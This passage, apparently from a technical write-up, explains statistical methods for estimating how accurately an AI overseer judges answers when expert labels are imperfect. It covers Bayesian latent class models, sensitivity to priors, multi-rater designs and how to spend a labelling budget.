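overseer's specificity = (0.30 × expert's sensitivity − 0.165) / (expert's sensitivity − 0.75)

overseer's sensitivity = (0.70 × expert's specificity − 0.115) / (expert's specificity − 0.25).

In the first formula, 0.30 is the share of items the overseer rejects, 0.165 is the share that only the expert accepts, and 0.75 is the expert's acceptance rate. The second formula uses the corresponding shares with acceptance and rejection swapped. Each denominator equals the expert's J times a share of the answers, the incorrect ones in the first formula and the correct ones in the second. For an expert with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.85, the denominators are 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Lowering the expert's assumed sensitivity by five percentage points reduces the first denominator by a third, while the same drop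 in assumed specificity reduces the second by only a twelfth.

The problem is worse for more accurate AI systems. If the same two raters judge a system that is right 95% of the time, the first denominator is only 0.0375. An analyst who assumes the expert's true sensitivity of 0.90 correctly estimates the overseer's specificity as 0.70, but assuming 0.91 gives 0.60 and assuming 0.89 gives 0.87. Nobody knows an expert's sensitivity to within one point, so an analyst can't use expert labels of this kind to determine how well an overseer catches the rare mistakes of an accurate system.

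Priors represent the analyst's uncertainty better than fixed values do. Suppose the analyst gives the expert's sensitivity a beta prior equivalent to 35 imaginary cases, as in the previous section, and gives the base rate and the overseer's accuracy uniform priors. With unlimited items, three prior means for the expert's sensitivity give the following results.

| Prior mean of expert's sensitivity | Overseer's specificity: median | 95% interval |
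|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.57 to 0.97 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.99 |

The medians differ by 18 points instead of 30, partly because of indirect learning. A prior centred on 0.85 puts much of its probability below the floor of 0.836. Removing that part raises the median for the expert's sensitivity to about 0.87, which lowers the estimate for the overseer. The intervals are wide and overlap heavily, so reporting the whole interval is much less likely to mislead readers than reporting only the median.

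### When only the agreement rate is known

Many studies report only how often two raters agree. Suppose an expert and an overseer agree on 80% of the items, their errors are independent, and each is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. Write a for the expert's accuracy and b for the overseer's. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b).

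Solving for b gives

b = (agreement − 1 + a) / (2a − 1).

With 80% agreement, a lower assumed expert accuracy implies a higher overseer accuracy. An expert accuracy of 95% implies an overseer accuracy of 0.75 / 0.90 = 83%, 90% implies 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5%, and 85% implies 0.65 / 0.70 = 93%.

To find the point where the two are equally accurate, we can rearrange the first equation as

(2a − 1) × (2b − 1) = 2 × agreement − 1 = 0.60.

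If a and b are equal, 2a − 1 is the square root of 0.60, or 0.775, so the expert and the overseer are both 88.7% accurate. An analyst who believes the expert is more accurate than that must conclude that the overseer is worse than the expert, and one who believes the expert is less accurate must conclude that the overseer is better. Either belief is defensible for a set of difficult questions.

The same equation shows how quickly the answer changes. Its slope is

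change in b per unit change in a = −0.60 / (2a − 1)²,

which is −0.94 when a is 0.90. An error of five points in the expert's assumed accuracy therefore shifts the overseer's estimated accuracy by almost five points in the opposite direction. At the tie the slope is exactly −1, and below it the overseer's estimate moves even faster than the expert's assumed accuracy.

Adding items reduces only the sampling error. With 100 items, the sampling error in b is about 5 points, which combines with a 5-point error from the prior to give a typical total error of about 7 points. The total falls to 5.2 points with 1,000 items and 5.0 with 10,000. Gustafson likewise argues that in medical studies, once sampling error is small compared with the error from the prior, researchers may do better to spend their money on something other than a larger sample.

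The probability that the overseer is more accurate than the expert also depends on the prior. With a prior for the expert centred on 90% and worth 35 cases, and a uniform prior for the overseer, this probability settles at about 36% as the number of items grows. That figure depends mostly on how much of the expert's prior lies below 88.7%, so it is not mainly a finding about the overseer.

Under the same assumptions, an analyst who has the full table of counts can estimate both accuracies without a prior, unless exactly half the answers are correct. The raters' acceptance rates supply the extra information needed. For Table A, this gives 87% for the expert and 80% for the overseer. Assuming that each rater is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers makes the model identified, but it also overstates the overseer's specificity by ten points, because the overseer in Table A actually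 rejects only 70% of incorrect answers.

### Should an analyst insist on an identified model?

The usual advice is to choose a design in which the data alone can determine every unknown. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients*, a study in Nairobi, gives the standard recommendation to use at least two populations with different infection rates, or at least three tests if there is only one population. The study used three tests in one population. Because the tests have different targets, it treated their errors as independent. However, two of the three look for antibodies, so a patient who produces few antibodies might test negative on both. Even when the data can determine every unknown in a model, the estimates can be wrong if an assumption such as independence is false.

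Gustafson questions whether identification deserves this priority. Analysts can make a model identified by simplifying it, for instance by treating an unknown quantity as known, or by expanding it, as Hui and Walter do by adding a second group. Gustafson compares both approaches with keeping the non-identified model and giving it a rough prior.

His example of simplification is a regression in which one variable is measured with an error of unknown size. The true variance of the error is 0.25 times that of the variable itself. An analyst who fixes this ratio at 0.50 gets an identified model, but the ratio is wrong by 0.25 however much data there is. An analyst who gives the ratio a uniform prior from zero to one gets a typical error of only 0.066 with 250 observations, because the spread of the data limits how large the ratio can be. The much smaller error under the uniform prior is good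 evidence against fixing an expert's accuracy at a single number.

In the simulated studies of the two-group design mentioned earlier, where the groups' base rates differ by only 0.07, Gustafson estimated the overall base rate both with the two-group model and with a model that ignored the groups. He gave all four accuracy figures the same rough prior, either Beta(18, 4), which has a mean of 0.82, or Beta(10, 1), which has a mean of 0.91. The table shows the typical error in two scenarios with different test accuracies.

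| Model and prior on the tests' accuracy | Error when the base rate is 0.30 | Error when the base rate is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, uniform | 0.064 | 0.133 |
| Two groups, Beta(18, 4) | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| One group, Beta(18, 4) | 0.019 | 0.076 |
| One group, Beta(10, 1) | 0.037 | 0.054 |

Both rough priors did better than the identified model with uniform priors, even though the identified model was correct in every respect. When both models have the Beta(18, 4) prior, whether the model is identified makes little difference. Gustafson concludes that a reasonable prior matters most in such cases.

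In a comment published with the paper, Jaeyong Lee pointed out that an earlier part of Gustafson's analysis was unfair because it used large-sample formulas in which the prior still helps the non-identified model but has no effect on the identified one. Lee expected a fairer calculation to shrink the difference between the models. The simulation supports this, since the two models have almost the same error when they use the same prior. Gustafson accepted that the simulations were the fairer test.

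Lawrence Joseph, who co-wrote the reanalysis of the parasite survey, doubted that the priors were as crude as Gustafson claimed. Beta(18, 4) puts 95% of its probability between 0.66 and 0.96, which is less than a third of the possible range. This objection seems more serious than Lee's for an AI oversight study. A doctor can often look up earlier trials of a test, but there may be no comparable evidence on how well a particular expert judges a particular AI system's answers.

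In the simulations, a reasonable-looking prior could also be badly misleading. In the scenario with a base rate of 0.15, one test had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of only 0.65. Under the Beta(18, 4) prior, both values are possible but somewhat unlikely. With that prior, the one-group model's 80% intervals contained the true base rate in only 4% of the simulated studies. The Beta(10, 1) prior, which gives more weight to higher accuracies, raised this to 91%.

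Gustafson's results also depend on the small gap between the groups' base rates. In another simulation, he drew the base rates at random, so that many gaps were large, and drew the tests' accuracies from one of his two priors. With accuracies drawn from Beta(18, 4), the two-group model with uniform priors had a typical error of 0.065, about the same as the non-identified model's 0.057 to 0.063. With accuracies drawn from Beta(10, 1), the two-group model's error was 0.025, compared with 0.043 to 0.047 for the non-identified model. An identified model is therefore worth using when the groups' base rates differ a lot.

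In a further simulation, Gustafson compared the two-group model that assumes independent errors with a larger, non-identified model that allows the tests to share errors. When the errors had a correlation of 0.125, the independent model's 80% intervals contained the true base rate in only 4% of the studies, against 74% for the larger model. However, the larger model's estimates were less accurate, with a typical error of 0.093 against 0.064. At a correlation of 0.25, the larger model's intervals contained the true base rate only 23% of the time, because its prior favoured weak correlations.

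Wesley Johnson argued in 2001 for splitting populations into groups to make models identified. In a later comment, he and Timothy Hanson wrote that they would now probably not go out of their way to find such a split, though they would still use an obvious one. They would also work hard to find independent information for the prior.

For oversight, this suggests using both informative priors on the expert and groups with different base rates. Two AI systems that answer the same questions can have base rates 0.40 apart, much larger than the small gaps that caused trouble in Gustafson's simulations, so such groups are worth using. But informative priors still help if the gap turns out smaller than expected, and a rough prior is better than a split into groups whose base rates barely differ.

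### Do rankings depend less on the prior?

An overseer's accuracy can be uncertain even when its place in a ranking is clear. If errors are independent, the better overseer in the ranking example has 1.3 times the J of the first, whatever the analyst assumes about the expert. Vossler and colleagues tested on real benchmarks whether rankings of AI models are similarly stable. They used two language models as judges, mostly Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which they chose because they make mistakes.

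Their Bayesian model has two settings that represent doubt about the judges: how well a judge is expected to tell good answers from bad, and how much a judge's behaviour may differ from one AI model to the next. They first assumed that judges treat every AI model alike, then changed one setting at a time and compared each new ranking with the original.

Changing the expected quality of the judges barely changed the rankings, whose correlation with the original rankings stayed above 0.99 on all five benchmarks. Letting the judges treat models differently had more effect on some benchmarks. The table shows these results and how often each method's 95% intervals contained a model's true rank. The bootstrap, the usual alternative, resamples the questions to measure sampling error but assumes the judges' scores are correct.

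| Benchmark | Correlation with original ranking, most doubt about constancy | True rank inside interval: Bayesian | True rank inside interval: bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | Above 0.95 | 89% | 56% |
| SummEval (summaries) | Above 0.95 | 92% | 73% |
| MT-Bench (conversations) | Above 0.95 | 100% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.86 | 74% | 37% |
| MMLU Pro (professional knowledge) | 0.77 | 100% | 47% |

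Vossler and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the models' scores are. On MT-Bench the models fall into clear tiers, so even large changes in the judges' assumed behaviour don't reorder them. On Omni-MATH many models have similar scores, so a small change is enough to reorder them.

The Bayesian intervals contain the true rank more often because they are wider. The rankings improved less. On GPQA, the Bayesian ranking had a correlation of 0.916 with the true one, slightly below the 0.922 from simply averaging the judges' scores. On MMLU Pro, its correlation was higher, at 0.940 against 0.884. The Omni-MATH results need some caution, because the "true" scores there came from language models that could see a reference solution, and any mistakes those models still made would count as truth.

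The stability across judge quality is also limited evidence, because Vossler and colleagues varied only the strength of one prior, which makes it impossible for a judge to give higher scores to worse answers. When they tried two priors of other shapes, some rankings reversed. The first favoured accurate judges but estimated their behaviour at each true score separately, and its ranking on GPQA had a correlation of −0.56 with the true one. The second linked a judge's behaviour at neighbouring scores but didn't require better answers to get higher scores. It worked as well as the main prior on GPQA, but its correlation on MMLU Pro was −0.89 because the estimates converged on the mirror solution. An analyst who only makes a prior stronger or weaker may therefore miss an assumption that the results depend on.

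### Checking and reporting the prior

Joseph recommends reporting results under a family of priors, from the most pessimistic reasonable view of the tests to the most optimistic. For an oversight study, an evaluator could ask several people who know the experts' work for plausible ranges for the experts' accuracy, and write down the resulting priors before looking at any overseer verdicts. If readers need a single range, Joseph suggests taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit across the priors. With the three priors on Table A's expert, this range for the overseer's specificity is 0.55 to 0.99.

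Gustafson prefers to average the priors and fit the model once, because averaging the separate results ignores how well each prior agrees with the data. For the three priors in Table A, the choice between these methods would make little difference. If the priors start with equal weight, unlimited data would change their weights only to 0.32, 0.37 and 0.31, in the order of the table. Because the priors agree almost equally well with the data, showing the three results separately makes more sense than hiding their disagreement in an average.

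The tie point is useful to report because readers can compare it with their own opinion of the experts. In the example with 80% agreement, it is 88.7%. Table A has many tie points because the expert's accuracy is described by two figures, sensitivity and specificity. If the expert's specificity is five points below the sensitivity, the expert and overseer have the same J when the expert's sensitivity is about 0.86 and specificity about 0.81. An analyst who claims that the overseer is worse than the expert should explain why the expert must be better than the tie point.

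Plotting each prior and its posterior on the same axes shows where the data added information. For Table A's expert, the Beta(31.5, 3.5) prior for sensitivity has a median of 0.91 and a 95% range from 0.78 to 0.97. With unlimited items, the posterior has a median of 0.90 and a range from 0.84 to 0.97. The two curves nearly coincide, except that the posterior lacks the prior's lower end. The plot for the overseer's specificity is easier to misread. The position of the posterior's peak comes largely from the expert's prior, but because the overseer's own prior is flat, the peak looks like strong evidence from the data. To detect this, the analyst has to change the expert's prior and see whether the overseer's curve moves.

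The analyst should also check whether the prior and the data conflict. Alan Gelfand and Sujit Sahu, who also commented on Gustafson's paper, suggested simulating the observable shares that a prior implies. If all four accuracy figures have a Beta(18, 4) prior and errors are independent, two raters should disagree on about 30% of the items on average. The 28% in Table A fits this well. A rate of 60% would suggest that at least one rater is much worse than the prior assumes, or that the two tend to make opposite mistakes.

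A conflict between the prior and the observed agreement rate doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Suppose an expert and overseer agree on 80% of the items, but the prior puts the expert's accuracy at 75%, give or take two points. If errors are independent, two raters who beat chance can't agree more often than either one is right, so the model has to raise the expert's accuracy to at least 80% and estimate that the overseer is nearly perfect. The prior may be too low, or the raters may share errors, in which case the overseer could be no better than the expert. An estimate close to 100% for an overseer is a reason to check the assumptions before trusting it. Finding no conflict proves little, since expert accuracies of 85%, 90% and 95% are all compatible with the same agreement rate.

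The EQUATOR Network's *STARD-BLCM* is a medical reporting standard for diagnostic accuracy studies that use Bayesian latent class models. Adapted from an older checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, it covers design, conduct and results, and requires researchers to describe and justify their priors for both the main analysis and the sensitivity analysis. Reviewers can also use it to assess published work. For *Accuracy of Tests for Diagnosis of Animal Tuberculosis*, three people read each selected study in parallel and compared it with STARD-BLCM.

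Researchers studying oversight could use most of the standard as it is, with experts and overseers in place of tests. They would also need to report what each rater saw before judging, because an overseer who has read the expert's reasoning can't plausibly make errors independent of the expert's. If researchers publish their code and the table of counts for every group, readers who disagree with the priors can rerun the analysis with their own.

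## What do a second expert label, or extra labels on some items, add?

A second expert label on every item can remove the need for a prior. The two experts and the overseer make three raters, and if they err independently and none of them is guessing, the data alone determine everyone's accuracy, apart from the mirror solution in which right and wrong answers are swapped.

### Solving for three raters

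Suppose a second expert, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, also judges the 1,000 items of Table A. This expert accepts 73% of them. The analyst can now compare three pairs of raters.

| Pair | Both accept | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and second expert | 61.95% | 0.072 |
| First expert and overseer | 58.5% | 0.060 |
| Second expert and overseer | 55.9% | 0.048 |

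Under independence, each covariance is the product of the two raters' J values and π × (1 − π), where π is the base rate. To isolate one rater, multiply the two covariances that involve that rater and divide by the third. For the first expert,

0.072 × 0.060 / 0.048 = 0.09 = J(first expert)² × π × (1 − π).

The other two J values cancel. The same step gives 0.0576 for the second expert and 0.04 for the overseer. The square roots are 0.30 for the first expert, 0.24 for the second and 0.20 for the overseer, and the three J values are in the same proportions.

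Only the base rate is still unknown. Comparing pairs can't determine it, but because no sensitivity or specificity can exceed one, it must lie between 0.59 and 0.86. The overseer's specificity must then lie between 0.54 and 0.80. Table A alone gave the same lower limit but no upper limit below one.

To find the base rate exactly, the analyst has to look at all three judgements of each item together. For each item, subtract each rater's acceptance rate from that rater's judgement (1 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect"), multiply the three differences, and average the result over all items. By the same reasoning as for pairs, this average equals

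J(first expert) × J(second expert) × J(overseer) × π × (1 − π) × (1 − 2π).

All three raters accept 49.2% of the items, which makes the average −0.0216. Dividing it by 0.30 × 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.0144 removes the J values:

−0.0216 / 0.0144 = −1.5 = (1 − 2π) / √(π × (1 − π)).

Squaring both sides gives π × (1 − π) = 1 / (1.5² + 4) = 0.16, so π is 0.80 or 0.20. The minus sign rules out 0.20. The square root of 0.16 is 0.40, so the J values are 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60 and 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. The overseer accepts incorrect answers at a rate of 0.70 − 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.30, so the estimated specificity is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, which matches the true value.

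Taking the negative square roots at the start would have led to the mirror solution. The method divides by a covariance, so it becomes unstable if any rater is close to guessing.

### How much is a second label worth?

The arithmetic is much shorter if the two experts are equally accurate and every rater is as accurate on correct answers as on incorrect ones. Suppose the experts agree with each other on 82% of the items, and each agrees with the overseer on 74%. If a is the experts' accuracy and b the overseer's, the agreement formula from the previous section gives

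(2a − 1)² = 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 = 0.80 and a = 0.90

(2a − 1) × (2b − 1) = 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48, so 2b − 1 = 0.60 and b = 0.80.

The experts are 90% accurate and the overseer 80%, and no prior was necessary.

Estimating the experts' accuracy from their agreement rate doesn't take many items. With 100 doubly labelled items, the agreement rate has a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100) = 0.038. An error in the agreement rate causes an error 1 / (2 × 0.80) = 0.625 times as large in the experts' accuracy, a, so the standard error of a is about 0.024. That is about half the 0.05 standard deviation of the Beta(31.5, 3.5) prior used earlier. About 23 doubly labelled items would be as informative as that prior.

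Second labels help less if sensitivity and specificity can differ. Suppose two experts both have the first expert's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85, and the overseer is the one from Table A. With 100 doubly labelled items, a standard large-sample calculation gives a standard error of 0.038 for the experts' sensitivity and 0.13 for their specificity. Matching the precision of a prior with a standard deviation of 0.05 would take about 60 items for sensitivity but about 650 for specificity, because only a fifth of the answers are incorrect.

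The estimate of the overseer's specificity depends mainly on the experts' sensitivity. With two labels on all 1,000 items, the standard error of the overseer's specificity is 0.042, which would give a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.78. With one label per item and the earlier priors, the interval was 0.57 to 0.97 even with unlimited items.

### Experts who share mistakes

These calculations treat agreement between experts as evidence that they are right. Suppose each expert is still 90% accurate, but both are wrong on 4% of the items instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. They then agree on 88% of the items, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 94%. If the overseer's errors are independent of theirs, its estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. If the experts always made the same mistakes, the second label would add no information, yet the formula would estimate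 their accuracy at 100% and the overseer's at 74%, its agreement rate with either expert.

The problem is worse if the overseer makes the same mistakes as the experts. Suppose all three raters misjudge the same 5% of the items and err independently on the rest, with overall accuracy still 90% for each expert and 80% for the overseer. The formula then gives 95% for the experts and 85% for the overseer.

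With three raters, there are no spare numbers for checking the independence assumption. A third expert would make four raters, giving 15 free numbers and, under independence, nine unknowns. An analyst could use the six spare numbers to check whether some pairs agree more than the model predicts. This would detect a misconception shared by two experts, but not necessarily one shared by all four raters.

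### Sample sizes in medical studies

Dendukuri and colleagues (2010) calculated how many people researchers need to test when every test is imperfect. For a proposed sample size, they drew true values from the priors, simulated test results, fitted the latent class model and recorded the width of the 95% credible interval. They repeated this many times at each sample size and adjusted the size until the average width was 0.1, or about 5 percentage points either way. If 100,000 people were still too few, they reported the required sample as infinite.

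The next table shows some of their results. "Moderate" tests have a sensitivity and specificity believed to lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and "good" tests between 0.85 and 0.95. All the tests err independently.

| Quantity to estimate | First two tests | Third test | People needed with two tests | With three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test's sensitivity | New and moderate | Good | Infinite | 2,120 |
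| New test's sensitivity | New and good | Moderate | 31,002 | 2,120 |
| Share infected, 30–50% | Both moderate | Good | Infinite | 654 |
| Share infected, 30–50% | Both good | Moderate | 463 | 397 |
| Share infected, 2–24% | Both moderate | Good | 3,368 | 222 |
| Share infected, 2–24% | Both good | Moderate | 132 | 133 |

The first two rows are closest to an oversight study, with the overseer as the new test and the experts as the established ones. The priors for the new test and the share infected are uniform. In the second row, adding a weaker expert to a good one reduces the number of items needed from 31,002 to 2,120. With two labels per item, that is 4,240 expert labels, about a seventh as many as with one expert. Extra labels are sometimes worthless, as in the last row, where two good tests already determine the infection rate and a moderate third one makes no real difference.

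A sample size that gives the desired precision on average can still fall short in an unlucky sample, so Dendukuri and colleagues also calculated the size at which 95% of possible datasets would give that precision. For the new test's sensitivity, this raised the requirement from 2,120 to 30,000 people. If the two established tests might share errors, meeting the average criterion would take nearly 10,000 people, and the stricter criterion couldn't realistically be met.

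Knowing the base rate helps a great deal. With a prior that put the share infected at about 70%, the sample size required to estimate the new test's sensitivity fell from 2,120 to 416 with three tests, and was only 440 with two. This is partly because most people in such a group are infected, and only infected people provide information about sensitivity.

The clearest case in which more people can't help is a study of the parasite *Strongyloides*. Dendukuri and colleagues used the results of the Montreal refugee survey as priors to plan a new study of the infection rate. No number of people could produce an interval of width 0.1 with either test alone or with both. The best they could plan for was a width of 0.3, which took fewer people with both tests than with either alone. Adding a third, independent test of only moderate accuracy made a width of 0.1 possible with 5,660 people, or 24,038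 under the stricter criterion. The usual formula, which ignores test errors, gives a sample size of at most 384.

A third test helped less in a planned study of tuberculosis. The study concerned a new method of identifying recent transmission from bacterial DNA, and one of the two established methods was thought to detect only 19% to 39% of such cases. Estimating the new method's sensitivity would require 17,300 people with all three methods, and no finite sample would be enough with only two. Dendukuri and colleagues recommend first running studies to learn more about the established methods. Similarly, an oversight team that doesn't know how good its experts are might do better to test them before collecting thousands of second labels.

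They didn't compare a third test with a second group of people, which the Hui–Walter design uses. We can make that comparison for the invented raters, with 2,000 expert labels in each case. The standard error of the overseer's specificity is 0.042 with two labels on each of Table A's items, and 0.029 with one label on each item in Tables A and B. Adding Table B gives the smaller error because the weaker AI system supplies 600 more incorrect answers, but this design requires the raters to be equally accurate for both systems.

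### When a different expert labels each item

Many datasets have a single label per item but use dozens of experts. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for data from many annotators. Most of these methods build on Dawid and Skene's 1979 latent class model, which gives each annotator their own error rates and assumes independent errors. The methods usually allow annotators to skip items, since having everyone label everything would cost too much.

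If no two experts judge the same item, adding experts doesn't help. Suppose M experts each judge a random share of the items and the overseer judges all of them. The data give the overseer's acceptance rate, plus each expert's acceptance rate and covariance with the overseer, for 2M + 1 numbers in total. The unknowns are the base rate and two accuracy figures for each of the M + 1 raters, or 2M + 3. There are always two more unknowns than numbers, just as with one expert.

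Experts can be ranked in the same way as overseers, because two experts' covariances with the overseer give the ratio of their J values. This is enough to identify a careless expert, but not to tell whether the best one is right 85% or 99% of the time.

Some overlap between experts fixes this. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues prove in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) that comparing annotators two at a time can be enough to recover everyone's error rates, even if no item has three labels. The proof also requires that, for each possible label, some annotator almost never gives it wrongly. With the labels "correct" and "incorrect", this means one expert with a specificity near one and one with a sensitivity near one (possibly the same person). Their weaker condition for larger sets of categories is equivalent to this one when there are only two.

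In the three-rater example, comparing raters in pairs could only place the base rate between 0.59 and 0.86. An expert with perfect specificity would bring the upper limit down to the true value, and one with perfect sensitivity would bring the lower limit up to it. Without such an expert, the analyst needs three judgements on some items, which an oversight study can get from two expert labels and an overseer verdict.

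An overseer who judges every item also links the experts to each other. If two experts label some of the same items, the three-rater solution gives their accuracies and the overseer's, and the overseer's accuracy then gives everyone else's. One overlapping pair is therefore enough in principle, but relying on it is risky, because if those two experts trained together and share a misconception, every estimate will be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest having every pair of annotators label some items in common. Ten experts make 45 pairs, so 20 items per pair means 900 doubly labelled items. Covering only some of the pairs requires fewer doubly labelled items and still shows whether any of those pairs agree unusually often.

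Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the annotators were simple classifiers and online workers. In one test, each classifier labelled a random fifth of the items. The method got 13% of the final labels wrong, compared with 20% for a majority vote. These error rates don't measure how well the method estimated the annotators' accuracy.

### A model's predictions as a second label

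Another early approach doesn't require workers to label the same items. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, point out that with one label per item, the standard way to fit the Dawid–Skene model rates every worker as perfect. This happens because the method starts by treating the majority label as the truth, and with only one label, the majority label is the worker's own.

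They replaced the missing second label with the prediction of a trained model:

1. Train an image classifier on all the single labels, including the wrong ones.
2. Compare each worker's labels with the classifier's predictions, and estimate the worker's error rates from the disagreements.
3. Train the classifier again, giving less weight to labels from unreliable workers.

This works if the classifier learns the general pattern without memorising individual mistakes. A worker who labels at random will disagree with the classifier more often than a careful worker does. In the main test, 100 simulated workers labelled 50,000 images, with one label per image, and the method did almost as well as one that knew the workers' true error rates. But the simulated workers were either always right or guessing, which makes them much easier to tell apart than two competent experts.

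The method seems poorly suited to expert labels. An oversight dataset may have only a few hundred items, too few for any classifier to learn which answers to graduate-level physics questions are correct. If the experts share a misconception, the classifier will learn it, and its predictions will appear to confirm their wrong labels. A modern language model doesn't need training on the experts' labels, so its answers could be treated as labels from a third rater of unknown accuracy, provided that the overseer isn't also a language model.

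More recently, Nakamura (2025) returned to second human labels in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*. The method has two people label a random subset of texts and combines their labels with a known fact about each text that the labellers don't see, such as a politician's party. This is close to a Hui–Walter design with the parties as groups. Nakamura assumes that errors are slips unrelated to the text's content, and warns that vague instructions undermine this assumption because labellers fill the gaps with their own rules. Experts' errors on hard questions would often depend on the content even with perfect instructions.

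### Too few raters of each kind

*BayesJudge* (October 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate two raters in practice. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of news summaries from SummEval, a dataset in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary. They added GPT-4o-mini as a judge and reran their model with smaller panels of human raters.

With one expert and one crowdworker, their estimated error rates were barely distinguishable. With one expert and three crowdworkers, the crowdworkers' error patterns became clear, but the expert's did not. The groups clearly differed only with two experts and four crowdworkers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model needs at least two raters of each type. This evidence is limited because they judged the separation by inspecting the estimates and had no true error rates for comparison. On simulated data, where the model's assumptions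 held, two people and two AI judges were enough to recover the people's error rates accurately.

On the full panel, the model using only human labels correctly predicted a left-out crowdworker's labels 69% of the time and a left-out expert's 44% of the time. Including the AI judge changed these figures to 42% and 65%. Zhang and colleagues traced the change to the estimated error rates. The five crowdworkers had dominated the model's estimate of the right answer, and adding the AI judge moved that estimate towards the experts' view. Adding a rater can therefore change the standard used to measure the other raters' accuracy.

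They also tested 303 comparisons from MT-Bench with exactly two human labels each. Their model correctly predicted left-out labels 71.3% of the time, versus 67.2% for the best alternative. The test set had only about 60 items, so the difference comes to about five labels and could easily be chance.

### Spending a fixed budget

A team that can afford 1,000 expert labels could label 1,000 items once, label 500 items twice, or mix the two. The next table compares these choices, assuming overseer verdicts cost almost nothing, as they do when the overseer is a language model. The accuracy column uses only agreement rates and the simple case above, where the experts are 90% accurate and the overseer is 80% accurate. The specificity column uses the raters from Table A, with two equally accurate experts. Only the first row uses the earlier priors.

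| Items with one label | Items with two labels | Standard error of overseer's accuracy | Standard error of overseer's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.041 | At least 0.10 |
| 900 | 50 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.024 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.020 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 500 | 0.021 | 0.06 |

As before, buying more single labels hardly helps. Even with 10,000 of them, the standard error of the overseer's estimated accuracy would be 0.038. Using a fifth of the budget to label 100 items twice helps much more. Beyond 250 doubly labelled items, the estimate of accuracy stops improving, but the estimate of specificity keeps improving. A team that cares most about missed errors should therefore label most or all of its items twice. With only 50 to 100 doubly labelled items, it should combine the prior with the new data.

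Khetan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about labeling budgets. They showed that when workers are at least 82.5% accurate, it is best to label as many items as possible, once each. But their goal was to train a good classifier, which benefits from more examples and can tolerate some wrong labels, whereas measuring an overseer requires knowing how often the labels are wrong.

Third labels add only a little precision. If experts are 90% accurate and there are 300 labels in total, the standard error of the experts' estimated accuracy is 0.019 with three labels on each of 100 items and 0.020 with two labels on each of 150 items. The main reason to buy some third labels is to check whether some experts make the same mistakes as each other.

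The items that get extra labels should be a random sample. Sending a second expert only the items where the first expert and the overseer disagree would bias the estimates, because the first expert is wrong more often on those items. In the simple case, where experts are right on 90% of items and the overseer on 80%, the first expert and the overseer disagree on 26% of items, and the expert is right on only 69% of those. A second expert would agree with the first on about 65% of the disputed items. An analyst who treated this as the experts' general agreement rate would estimate the experts' accuracy at 78% and the overseer's at 93%.

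Choosing easy items causes the opposite error. If the experts are 97% accurate on short, clear questions and the team labels only those twice, the overseer's estimated accuracy falls to 76%. Nakamura gives the same warning about labelling only short or obvious texts.

A team can still concentrate on disputed items if it knows each item's chance of selection. It could get a second label for every disputed item and for a random fifth of the rest, then count each item from that fifth five times when calculating the agreement rate. With 1,000 items, this takes about 410 second labels and gives the right agreement rate on average. The team can't make this correction if experts choose which items to judge, because nobody knows how likely they were to choose each one.
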